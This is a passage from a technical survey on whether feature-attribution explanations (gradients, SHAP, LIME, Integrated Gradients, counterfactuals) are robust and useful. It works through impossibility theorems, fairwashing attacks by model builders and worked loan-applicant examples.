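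In the image experiments, projection removed most of the manipulation, and the maps of the original and altered networks looked alike again. When the researchers trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations directly, the explanations stayed much further from the target, even with more than twice the weight on the explanation.

Projection makes an explanation less faithful to the model. The projected explanation is the same for a bank that uses only income and one that uses only tax, so it cannot show which feature is in the formula. It also depends on the units. If the bank records tax in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the projected values become 0.006 for income and 0.024 for tax, and tax now looks more important than income.

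The method also requires an estimate of the manifold. For the simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, and derived the tangent directions from those. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

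*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) points out the further difficulty that the best image generators of the time needed nearly as many internal dimensions as there are pixels. A tangent space that large excludes almost no directions. Newer generative models may help. *GeoEdit* (2026) estimates tangent directions from a diffusion model and bounds the error, although it is meant for image editing. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) computes attributions along paths learned by a generative model, but does not prove that the paths stay on the manifold.

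Off-manifold slopes also affect explanations when nobody has manipulated the model. Bordt and colleagues measured the share of a gradient that lies in the data manifold's tangent space. It was larger than for a random vector on all their datasets, but smaller than for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or the gradient multiplied by the input. They also showed that a network can generalise well without its gradients aligning with the manifold, so high test accuracy is no evidence that an explanation describes realistic changes to the input.

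### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a builder can hide discrimination from these methods by making a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones. They started from a model that labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. After they modified it in this way, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them.

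The models built to deceive LIME kept all of the biased predictions, while those built to deceive SHAP kept only 75% to 91% of them, depending on the dataset. The deception depended on how well the model could distinguish artificial inputs from real ones.

Auditors have some ways to detect this attack. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated it and found that a quality score called AXE always rated the correct explanation above the false ones. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

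Counterfactual explanations have a different weakness, because many algorithms search for the nearest approved input step by step, and a small change in the starting point can lead to a different answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seem to give men and women equally demanding advice on how to get approved, until someone slightly changes the men's data. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year produced much easier advice. Across two datasets and four search algorithms, such changes made the distance to the approved input 1.8 to 20 times shorter for the favoured group.

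Projection onto the manifold would probably not prevent this. On the crime dataset, the manipulated models' advice after the small change was at least as realistic as an ordinary model's advice. Adding random noise to the starting point worked better. In the worst case, it reduced the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, although the manipulated model's accuracy also fell from 81% to 75%.

### How a method removes features

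SHAP and similar methods measure a feature's importance by how the prediction changes when the feature is removed. A model needs a value for every feature, so the removed value must be replaced. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares three ways to do this. Baseline removal inserts a fixed value. Marginal removal averages the prediction over values from the whole dataset, ignoring the remaining features. Conditional removal averages it only over values that are plausible given the remaining features.

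Take an applicant who earns $50,000 and pays $20,000 in tax, and suppose that the average applicant earns $40,000. Marginal removal of her tax pairs her income with other people's tax bills, which creates applicants who cannot exist. Conditional removal always restores $20,000, because her income determines her tax. The two formulas from the tax example then give these attributions for income and tax, in that order:

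| Score | Gradient | Projected gradient | Shapley value, marginal | Shapley value, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × income | 0.10, 0 | 0.086, 0.034 | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.25 × tax | 0, 0.25 | 0.086, 0.034 | 0, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Lin and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let f and f′ be two models, and let δ be the largest difference between their outputs. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, each with some features removed. If each prediction changes by at most δ, each attribution changes by at most 2δ. Over d features, this gives

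‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · δ

For conditional removal, δ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs on the data manifold, but for baseline and marginal removal it is the largest difference over all possible inputs, which someone building a model can make large without changing its predictions on real data. A more detailed bound uses Q, the probability that a filled-in input is realistic. If the models differ by at most δ on realistic inputs and all outputs lie between −B and B, a prediction with features removed can change by at most Qδ + 2B(1 − Q). When Q is close to zero, this bound is close to 2B, which already follows from the range of the outputs.

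Lin and colleagues' usefulness condition requires each feature's attribution to lie between the smallest and largest effects of adding that feature to any set of other features. Shapley values satisfy this condition.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network on census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to hide its dependence on sex. The predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. With marginal removal, the importance of sex fell to zero, but with conditional removal it stayed similar to before.

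Conditional removal gives credit to features that the formula never uses, as the table shows for tax. This may suit an auditor looking for discrimination through proxies, but not an engineer who wants to know which inputs the code reads. Conditional removal is also less robust to changes in the input, because a small change in one feature can greatly alter which values are plausible for the others. Lin and colleagues' bound for input changes grows from a multiple of L, the model's Lipschitz constant, to the same multiple of L + 2BM, where M measures how quickly the plausible values shift. Like projection, conditional removal also requires learning the data distribution, which the proofs assume is known exactly.

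### Uncertainty away from the data

Epistemic uncertainty should be high where there are no data, so it could in principle flag explanations that rest on undetermined behaviour. In the tax example, suppose that before seeing any data an analyst gives each of the two weights an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited noise-free data then establish only that the income weight plus 0.4 times the tax weight equals 0.1. The score of every real applicant is certain, but the income weight has a mean of 0.086 and a standard deviation of 0.37, and the tax weight has a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.93. The means match the projected gradient, and the large standard deviations show that the data do not determine how to divide the credit between income and tax.

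We are inferring that this would work for deep networks. Anders and colleagues argue that training leaves the off-manifold slopes essentially random, but they do not test whether an uncertainty estimate would expose them. The same inference applies to LIME and SHAP. Their artificial inputs are often easy to distinguish from real ones, so they should produce high uncertainty.

Such a warning would be of little use coming from a builder suspected of manipulating the model, because the builder also controls the uncertainty it reports. A builder could train every member of an ensemble to give the same false explanation, and their agreement would look like certainty. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the training method that Anders and colleagues used for single networks. An auditor with access to the training data could train a separate ensemble and measure how much its explanations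 vary. This would show whether the data determine the explanation, but not whether the builder had tampered with the deployed model.

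## Advice on how to change a decision cannot always vary smoothly

The manipulations described so far require an intent to deceive, but Fokkema and colleagues prove a limit that applies to honest explanations of a fixed model. For some continuous models, advice that helps every user who can improve her outcome must change abruptly between almost identical users.

### When an attribution counts as useful

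Recourse is a person's ability to change a decision by changing her own data. Fokkema and colleagues assume that she can move at most a distance δ from her current input x, using only changes from a permitted set. For example, the set may exclude changes to her age, or changes to more than two features. A utility function u(x, y) measures how much she benefits from moving from x to y, and she is satisfied if this benefit reaches a threshold τ. The utility could be the new score, the increase in the score, or the ratio of the new score to the old.

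Let T(x) be the set of inputs that are within her reach, permitted and good enough. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α (y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

The attribution points from her input towards one that would satisfy her. Its length does not matter, because α can be any positive number. If several directions would work, any of them is acceptable. The attribution can be zero only if she is already satisfied.

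This condition is easy to meet on its own, because a counterfactual method that always finds the nearest satisfactory input meets it automatically. The definition also places no requirement on the lender when a user's T(x) is empty, which may be common. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that 22.2% of the denied individuals in one dataset had a prediction that no permitted change could alter, so any explanation highlighting features would mislead them.

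Fokkema and colleagues prove that for every utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, every δ above zero and every τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Any method that satisfies a Lipschitz bound is continuous, so no recourse-sensitive method for such a model can satisfy one.

The theorem has two mild conditions. Some change in the output must be good enough for the user, but leaving the output unchanged must not be. The input space must also contain a line segment longer than δ along which changes are permitted.

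### The proof for a parabola

Take a single feature x and the model f(x) = x². Suppose that a user can move x by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. If she moves the full distance to the left, her gain is

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

This is at least 1 when x is 0.75 or less. Above 0.75, no shorter step to the left works either. By symmetry, moving right works when x is −0.75 or more. Every user therefore has at least one way to succeed, and those between −0.75 and 0.75 have two.

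The attribution must be negative at x = −1, where only a move to the left works, and positive at x = 1, where only a move to the right works. A continuous function that is negative at −1 and positive at 1 must be zero somewhere in between. But an attribution of zero is not allowed there, because every user can succeed, but only by moving. So no continuous attribution method is recourse sensitive for this model.

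The proof for other utilities replaces the parabola with a flat valley between two plateaus. Users near either edge of the valley can reach only the nearer plateau, while users in the middle can reach both. With more features, the same valley runs along one line in the input space.

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must fail somewhere on the parabola. It returns 2x, which points in a direction that works everywhere except at x = 0. Nearby points can still mislead users, who consider an attribution's length as well as the direction used in the definition. At x = 0.01, SmoothGrad returns 0.02, which suggests that the feature hardly matters, but increasing x by 2 would raise the output by 4.04. Any method with Lipschitz constant L has this problem, because its attributions are smaller than m in magnitude throughout an interval of width 2m/L around the point where they pass through zero.

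Integrated Gradients fails over a much larger range. Suppose f(x) = e^(−x²), the baseline is 0, and a user wants to divide the output by at least e. The same arithmetic applies, because moving from x to y divides the output by e^(y² − x²). Integrated Gradients returns e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative for every x except 0. Read as advice, a negative value means moving left, but users above 0.75 can succeed only by moving right. The value is correct as a comparison of the user's output with the baseline's, but it is a mistake to read it as advice on which way to move.

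### A circle and a rejected photograph

Counterfactual methods fail in the opposite way, because they are recourse sensitive but discontinuous. On the parabola, the nearest sufficient change is about +1 at x = 0.001 and about −1 at x = −0.001.

Fokkema and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else. The shortest way for a refused user to be accepted is to move straight away from the centre, so a user at (0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the right, and a user at (−0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the left. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and any direction chosen there differs sharply from the advice given to some users close by.

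Another method can avoid the jump if users can move far enough, but the example only requires their reach to exceed 1. If everyone can move by 2, "increase the first feature" works for every user, because anyone inside can cross the whole circle. This constant explanation is perfectly robust and useful. If the reach is between 1 and 2, a user close to the edge cannot get to the far side, so her advice must not point straight through the centre. A continuous pattern of arrows with this property must be zero somewhere inside the circle, by the same topological argument that proves Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but zero is not allowed there. The impossibility theorem requires the line to be longer than δ, which excludes cases where everyone can reach the same place.

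The researchers also tried existing methods on a model that checks profile pictures. One researcher suggested this example because the Dutch railways kept rejecting his photograph for a transport card and he could not work out why. They made 53 greyscale pictures from one icon of a person by varying the brightness of the person and the background. The model accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightnesses of the person and the background is at least 5,961.34, so the two must differ by at least about 77 brightness levels.

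For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME correctly indicated that a darker background would help. For another, every method gave all pixels the same value, which was zero for the gradient-based methods, tiny and negative for SHAP, and large and positive for a version of LIME with hand-drawn regions. Following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged, although darkening the background would still have worked.

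This model is the same parabola, with the difference in brightness in place of x. In the second picture, the person and the background are equally bright, so the user could make either one darker, and the gradient is zero. The researchers built the model to show this effect, so the experiment does not measure how often it happens in practice.

### Which models have the problem

The theorem guarantees that a problematic model exists for each utility, but not every model is problematic. For example, a linear model avoids the problem when the user wants a particular class, because the shortest path to that class has the same direction for everyone outside it.

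Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is both continuous and recourse sensitive if applicants can change every feature and the accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each refused applicant then has exactly one nearest accepted point. This point never moves further than the applicant does, by a standard result in geometry, so the advice has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

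The bank's formula from the first example satisfies this condition, because the region where the score is at least 0.70 is convex. Advice to change only the balance also varies gradually. Our applicant, who earns $50,000, needs a balance of $14,000, and someone who earns $51,000 needs about $13,700.

A small change to the rule brings the problem back. Suppose another bank lends to anyone who earns at least $60,000 or has at least $14,000 saved. Our applicant earns $50,000, has $4,000 saved and can move a straight-line distance of at most $10,000, so she can only just reach either threshold. Someone with one cent less in savings can reach only the income threshold, and someone with one cent less in income can reach only the savings threshold. For advice to vary continuously, the applicant's own advice would have to match both "raise only your income" and "raise only your savings", so it would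 have to be zero. If the maximum distance were different, a different applicant would be in this position.

Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have such cases, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic feature. They give an exact test for a single feature. If no user is already satisfied, a continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when one can divide the users with recourse into two groups that do not touch, one that should move left and one that should move right. The test extends to several features if each user can change only one of them. Fokkema and colleagues leave open the case where a user can change several at once.

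Jumps in the advice are rare when the user wants a particular class and has no constraints, because the points with more than one nearest accepted input have zero total volume. Fokkema and colleagues argue that each jump still affects a whole neighbourhood of users, since everyone close to it can find a similar person who received very different advice.

How many users this affects depends on what counts as similar. If the values of x on the parabola are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and users compare themselves with everyone within 0.1, only 1% can find someone with the opposite advice. But a model with many separate accepted regions has many places where the advice switches, and in extreme cases every user is near one. The paper does not measure the share of users affected for any real model.

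If one property must be dropped, the researchers would keep recourse, because the advice is meant to help the user. That is reasonable for a loan applicant, but she still has a legitimate complaint if her neighbour gets advice that is easier to follow. In the manipulated models of Slack and colleagues, such differences concealed discrimination.

### When the decision itself jumps

All these models are continuous. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, consider models whose output jumps. They call an explanation E locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all x′ near x,

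d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Here d is the distance between two explanations. If arbitrarily small changes to the input x can change the output by at least η, they must also change a locally faithful explanation by at least cη, so the explanation cannot be continuous at x.

This result is much less surprising than the theorem on recourse, because its usefulness condition almost contains the conclusion. The condition is also so strict that the constant gradient of a linear model fails it, even though this gradient describes the model perfectly. Sengupta and colleagues use the same gradient as their example of perfect stability.

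The theorem applies to the yes-or-no decision that a bank makes by comparing a score with a threshold, but not to the scores of ordinary neural networks, which are continuous. However, two applicants on opposite sides of the threshold receive different decisions, so robustness in the usual sense does not require their explanations to match.

The jump in the decision may still deserve scrutiny. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes using counterfactuals to find nearly identical people who received different decisions, because such a pair can be grounds for a challenge. It notes that some jumps are justified, as when one loan applicant is 17 and the other is 18. Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from its jumps, but smoothing a model that applies a legal age limit would change the rule.

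### Several options instead of an average

The theorem on recourse concerns methods that return a single attribution, so Fokkema and colleagues suggest changing what the method returns. One possibility is to give advice in terms of more abstract features. For the profile pictures, "increase the contrast" would be correct for everyone and never change abruptly, though it leaves the user to decide how. This requires a feature on which the model depends in a simple way, and most networks do not come with one.

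Their other suggestion, which they call preliminary, is a set-valued explanation that lists many or all of the directions that provide recourse. The user at x = 0 on the parabola would learn that she can move either left or right. Continuity then has to apply to sets. The suitable notion is hemi-continuity, which requires that a small change in the input neither make an option disappear nor introduce one far from all the existing options.

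Advice can vary smoothly for refused users in the circle if it offers a range of directions instead of just one. At the centre every direction works, and as a user moves towards the edge, the range narrows gradually around the shortest way out.

On the parabola, however, the list must still jump. "Move right" works at x = 1 but not at x = −1, so it must enter the list somewhere between them. It cannot grow gradually from zero, because zero is forbidden. If the list contains every working option, "move right" appears suddenly at −0.75. Always listing both directions would avoid the jump, but users beyond 0.75 on either side would then receive one option that fails, without knowing which. Set-valued explanations therefore weaken the conflict but do not always remove it. When an option appears or disappears, it is the one at the limit of the user's reach, and she keeps the easier one.

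*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for counterfactuals. It considers a method that lists every accepted input whose distance from the user is within ε of the shortest possible. Suppose two refused users are a distance r apart. The first user's closest accepted input is at most r further from the second user than from the first, and the second user's shortest distance to an accepted input is at most r less than the first's. That input is therefore at most 2r further from the second user than the second user's own closest accepted input, so it stays on the list if r is below ε/2. Inputs at the edge of the list have no such guarantee, since an arbitrarily small change in the user's position can remove them.

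The full list can be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it with a few varied options. They start from accepted examples in the training data, keep those closest to the user, and discard any that lie in nearly the same direction as a closer one. They then search along the line from the user to each remaining example for the first point where the decision changes.

They compared this method with DiCE, a standard tool for generating varied counterfactuals, on small neural networks. Each method returned at most five options, first for an input and then for a slightly noisy copy of it. On the three datasets with results in the main text, their lists changed 37% to 45% less than DiCE's, measured by the straight-line distance between the worst-matched options. Their method took at most 0.3 seconds per input, whereas DiCE took more than a minute. Results varied widely between inputs, and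 the test used only random noise.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that computes a whole region of acceptable changes rather than a short list, so a user who does not follow the advice exactly can still change the decision.

The average of several changes that work may not work itself, which is a problem for uncertainty quantification. At x = 0 on the parabola, the nearest sufficient changes are −1 and +1, and their average is 0, the same value that an irrelevant feature would get. Adding an interval around the average does not help, because an interval from −1 to +1 suggests that the feature's effect is uncertain and may be zero, when only the two endpoints of the interval are sufficient changes. At the second bank, the average of "earn $10,000 more" and "save $10,000 more" is "earn $5,000 more and save $5,000 more",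 which leaves the applicant below both thresholds.

Averaging makes the advice continuous, but the theorem implies that continuous advice must fail for some inputs. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x, record +1 when the nearest change is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, and average the results. The average moves smoothly from −1 to +1 as x increases, and it is zero at x = 0, where it favours neither direction. At x = 0.01 it is only 0.08. An ensemble would behave similarly if the bottom of the parabola were at a slightly different point for each member, since near x = 0 the nearest change would be to the left for some members and to the right for others.

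A distribution over the options keeps the information that the average loses, and it can satisfy a stricter requirement than a set can. Between x = −0.75 and x = 0.75, the weight on "move right" can rise steadily from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on "move left". The weights then change continuously, and no option that fails has a positive weight, because each new option enters with a weight of zero. But the explanation has to show the whole two-peaked distribution, because a lender that draws one option at random can send opposite letters to identical applicants.

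These weights are not probabilities of success. At x = 0 both options are certain to work, even though each has a weight of one half. As with max(x₁, x₂) earlier, the model is completely known, so the spread is neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty.

A set of options resembles a prediction set in conformal prediction, which may contain both "repays" and "defaults". This comparison is an inference that Fokkema and colleagues do not make, and it is imperfect. A prediction set with both labels means that the outcome is uncertain, since the borrower will do only one of the two things, but a set of options can contain several correct answers. A 90% guarantee for a set of options could therefore mean that every option works with that probability or only that at least one does, and anyone offering the guarantee must first decide which.

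Probability has a clearer meaning when the model may change before the user acts. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Forel and colleagues (2024) developed counterfactuals for random forests and other ensembles that come with a probabilistic guarantee that the advice will remain valid after random retraining. An applicant choosing between a higher income and larger savings could use the probability that each option will remain valid.

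## SHAP and Integrated Gradients can leave a user guessing about the model

The theorem on recourse requires an attribution to be both useful and continuous. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) drops the continuity requirement. It counts an attribution as useful if a user who sees it can answer a question about how the model behaves near her input more reliably than by guessing. For a large group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the paper proves that no rule for reading the attribution guarantees this, even when the attribution is computed exactly and no attacker is involved.

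### Completeness and linearity

An attribution is complete if its entries add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline distribution:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f(X), with X drawn from the baseline

The baseline can also be a single input. Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients is complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. The output's rate of change along the path is the sum of each feature's gradient times its rate of movement, and integrating this rate gives the total change. SHAP is complete because switching the features one at a time, in any order, moves the score from its value at the baseline to its value at the input.

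Linearity, in the form that Bilodeau and colleagues use, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, feature j must get the attribution that it would get if f_j were the whole model. Together, the two properties leave only one possible value:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j(X_j)

This formula depends only on the value of f_j at the input and its average over the baseline, so it doesn't describe how f_j behaves near the input unless the baseline lies there.

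The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. It also does not cover Shapley values with conditional removal, because they violate this form of linearity when features are correlated, as in the earlier tax example.

### Four models and an applicant with $4,000

Suppose that a bank's score depends only on the applicant's balance. She has $4,000, and the baseline is a typical applicant with $10,000. With a single feature, every complete method must return the score at $4,000 minus the score at $10,000. Here are four models the bank might be using, with straight lines between the balances shown:

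| Model | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Attribution | Effect of saving a little more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.30 | raises the score |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.30 | lowers the score |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | none |
| D | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | raises the score |

Models A, B and C give the applicant the same score and the same attribution, but saving another $1,000 would help her under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D are identical from $3,000 to $5,000 but have different attributions.

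Under model D, the balance has an attribution of zero although it affects her score. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) list the belief that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant among the common misreadings of explanations. The zero correctly indicates that she and the typical applicant have the same score. Sarpong and Commey believe that attribution failures arise when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer, and this is a clear example.

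### Why no test beats a coin

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about how the model's output changes when one feature moves by up to a chosen distance δ and the others stay fixed. To check for a spurious feature, such as a watermark in a photograph, the user tests the null hypothesis that the output is constant over this range against the alternative that it varies noticeably. For recourse, she tests whether the output increases or decreases with the feature.

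A test is any rule that converts the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of not rejecting the null when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that if the model class can represent piecewise linear functions, then every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

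specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a biased coin achieves.

To prove this, we start with two models that have the same output at the input itself, one whose local behaviour fits the null hypothesis and one whose local behaviour fits the alternative. We leave both unchanged within δ of the input. Outside that range, we raise or lower each model's output until its average over the baseline gives a chosen attribution v. This is possible whenever part of the baseline lies outside the range, as $10,000 does in the table. The two models then have the same attribution but different local behaviour.

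The test uses only v, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both models. Its sensitivity is its lowest rejection probability over all models that fit the alternative, so it is at most h. Likewise, its specificity is at most 1 − h, so the two sum to at most 1. The attributions of the other features would not help the user, because the other one-feature functions can be the same in both models.

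### How often it goes wrong

The theorem is a worst-case result. One pair of difficult models is enough to bring the guaranteed rates down to chance, so a test could succeed on nearly every model a bank would use without contradicting the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case. For a simple family of random polynomials, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Their proof takes the baseline's mean to be zero. A small calculation gives the same figure. Let f(x) = ax + bx², and draw a and b independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Suppose that the input is x = 1 and the baseline has mean 0 and variance 1. Then

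attribution = (a + b) − b = a

slope at the input = a + 2b

The attribution has the wrong sign when b has the opposite sign to a and is more than half as large in absolute value. The signs of a and b differ half the time. Since b is larger than a in absolute value half the time, it is more than half as large at least that often. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases, and in three eighths if the coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

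An error rate of a quarter is still better than guessing, which is wrong half the time. So the average-case result is much weaker than the theorem, and it does not rule out attributions that help with most models.

The experiments give more direct evidence about real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets and examined 20 examples per network. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions, then compared the answers with each network's behaviour. They report that the pairs of sensitivity and specificity lie near the line expected from random guessing, both for recourse on a table of wine-quality measurements and for spurious features on CIFAR-10 images.

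Someone might want to change one measurement in a table, so it makes sense to ask whether raising or lowering it would help. For a photograph, it is more natural to ask whether the network depends on a region at all, since hardly anyone wants to change a single pixel.

Accuracy alone would have made the methods look better than they are. If the output increases with the feature in 80% of cases, a user who always answers "increases" is right 80% of the time without learning anything from the attribution. In the experiments, accuracy often exceeded 50% because the answers were unbalanced, but it did not exceed what guessing could achieve on the same data.

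### How much freedom the model needs

*Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on networks that build their explanations into their predictions, calls the theorem unsurprising on the grounds that it assumes highly complex models. The table above suggests that the theorem also applies to simple ones. Model B has a single kink, which one ReLU unit can produce, and Bilodeau and colleagues stress that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

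*Sum-of-Parts* gives evidence that simple models cause problems for feature attributions under a different usefulness condition. The condition requires the attributions of any set of features to add up to the drop in output when those features are removed. For example, a model might multiply d features that all equal 1, with removal setting a feature to 0. Removing any or all of them lowers the output by 1. With two features, each attribution would have to be 1, and so would their sum, which is impossible. The bank's original formula, income times balance, has the same problem.

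The paper conjectures that the total error of the best attribution, summed over all possible sets of features, grows exponentially with the number of features, d. The number of sets also grows exponentially, so the average error per set can still be small. At 20 features, the paper's fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over about a million sets, or 0.18 per set. Assigning credit to groups of features instead removes the error altogether for polynomials, with at most one group per term, but it doesn't show the applicant whether to raise or lower her balance.

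Whether an attribution leaves the user guessing depends on how nonlinear the model can be between the input and the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that if a model is smooth enough, every attribution that is complete, linear and zero for unused features equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder that vanishes for linear models. For a linear score, the applicant could recover the slope exactly by dividing the attribution by the distance from the baseline, which gives −0.30 / −6 = 0.05 per $1,000.

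For a curved one-feature model, the same division gives the average slope between the input and the baseline. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most M times half the distance, or 3M here. The two therefore must have the same sign if M is below 0.05/3, about 0.017. Low curvature also protected gradients from input manipulation, so reducing a network's curvature can make its explanations more informative as well as more robust.

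Limiting a model's slope but not its curvature is not enough to keep SHAP and Integrated Gradients from leaving a user guessing. None of the four models in the table has a slope steeper than 0.07. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise constructs a family of Lipschitz continuous regression models with misleading SHAP scores.

### Moving the baseline closer, or using the gradient

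The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about, so one way to avoid this result is to move the baseline closer to the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) does this with Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares the input with nearby reference points. With a reference balance of $3,500, the attributions for models A, B and C are 0.025, −0.025 and 0, so the applicant can tell the models apart.

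However, the reference points must not surround the input evenly. If half of them are at $3,000 and half at $5,000, their average score is 0.20 under all three models and every attribution is zero. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes the same effect for a baseline centred on the input, where Shapley values differ from zero only for functions with strong evenness or nonlinearity, so a steady upward trend cancels out.

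The gradient also separates A, B and C, with values of 0.05, −0.05 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds where complete and linear methods fail, if the question is local enough. How local it must be again depends on curvature. If the slope is 0.05 and the second derivative is at most 0.01 in size, the slope is certain to stay positive within $5,000 of the input in either direction. In a ReLU network, a kink may lie arbitrarily close to the input, and the gradient does not show whether one does.

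The gradient is also fragile under small changes to the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* lists greater instability than SHAP as one drawback of local linear approximations. A user who switches from SHAP to the gradient may therefore get an answer to her question but lose some robustness.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can query the model can do that instead of relying on the attribution. The applicant's question about another $1,000 takes one query at $5,000, which returns 0.25 for model A, 0.15 for model B and 0.20 for model C.

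Detecting whether a feature matters anywhere within a range takes more. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that the user wants to detect any difference of at least ε from the current score within a distance δ. She queries n random values in the range and concludes that the feature matters if any score differs from the current one. A constant model never triggers this rule, so its specificity is 1. If a random query reveals a relevant feature with probability q, then

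sensitivity = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In their summary, Bilodeau and colleagues give q as 2ε/(Lδ), which is too high under the definitions used here. The score might change only at the end of the range, and as steeply as L allows. The queries that reveal the change then cover a length of ε/L out of a total of 2δ, so the safe value of q is ε/(2Lδ), a quarter of theirs.

Suppose the range is $2,000 either side of the applicant's balance, the maximum slope is 0.2 per $1,000, and the smallest difference of interest is 0.04. The printed formula gives q = 0.2, which requires 21 queries for a sensitivity of 99%. The safe value is q = 0.05, which requires 90. Twelve evenly spaced queries, including both ends of the range, would be certain to detect every difference of 0.04 or more, because the score could not deviate by as much as 0.04 between neighbouring points.

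The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together, because q is then raised to the power of the number of features. Even if q is 0.4 for one feature, it is about 0.0001 for ten, and a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues work through a ten-feature case that also needs roughly 20,000. An auditor with a copy of the network may be able to run that many, but a loan applicant has no such access. The calculation also needs a value for L, which is hard to establish for a deep network. Without one, no finite number of matching scores can prove that a feature is irrelevant.

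Still, the approach has the advantage of starting from the question. Bordt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that if a measure of a fairness property already exists, an auditor should compute it rather than try to infer the property from a general-purpose explanation. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean or the p-value, which are useful only when people know which question each one answers. Feature attribution methods were all meant to show which features are important, but their very different results suggest to Bordt and colleagues that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea.

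### A narrow error bar around an uninformative number

Enough sampling can make a SHAP value very precise. Suppose the applicant's letter reports an attribution of −0.30 ± 0.001. The interval is correct under models A, B and C, but she still does not know whether to save more. Error bars for attributions, whatever method produces them, show how precisely the number is known but not whether it bears on her decision.

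Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to measure the second quantity. They define the value of a signal as the improvement it allows in the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker:

value = (expected payoff of the best choice after seeing the signal) − (expected payoff of the best choice without it)

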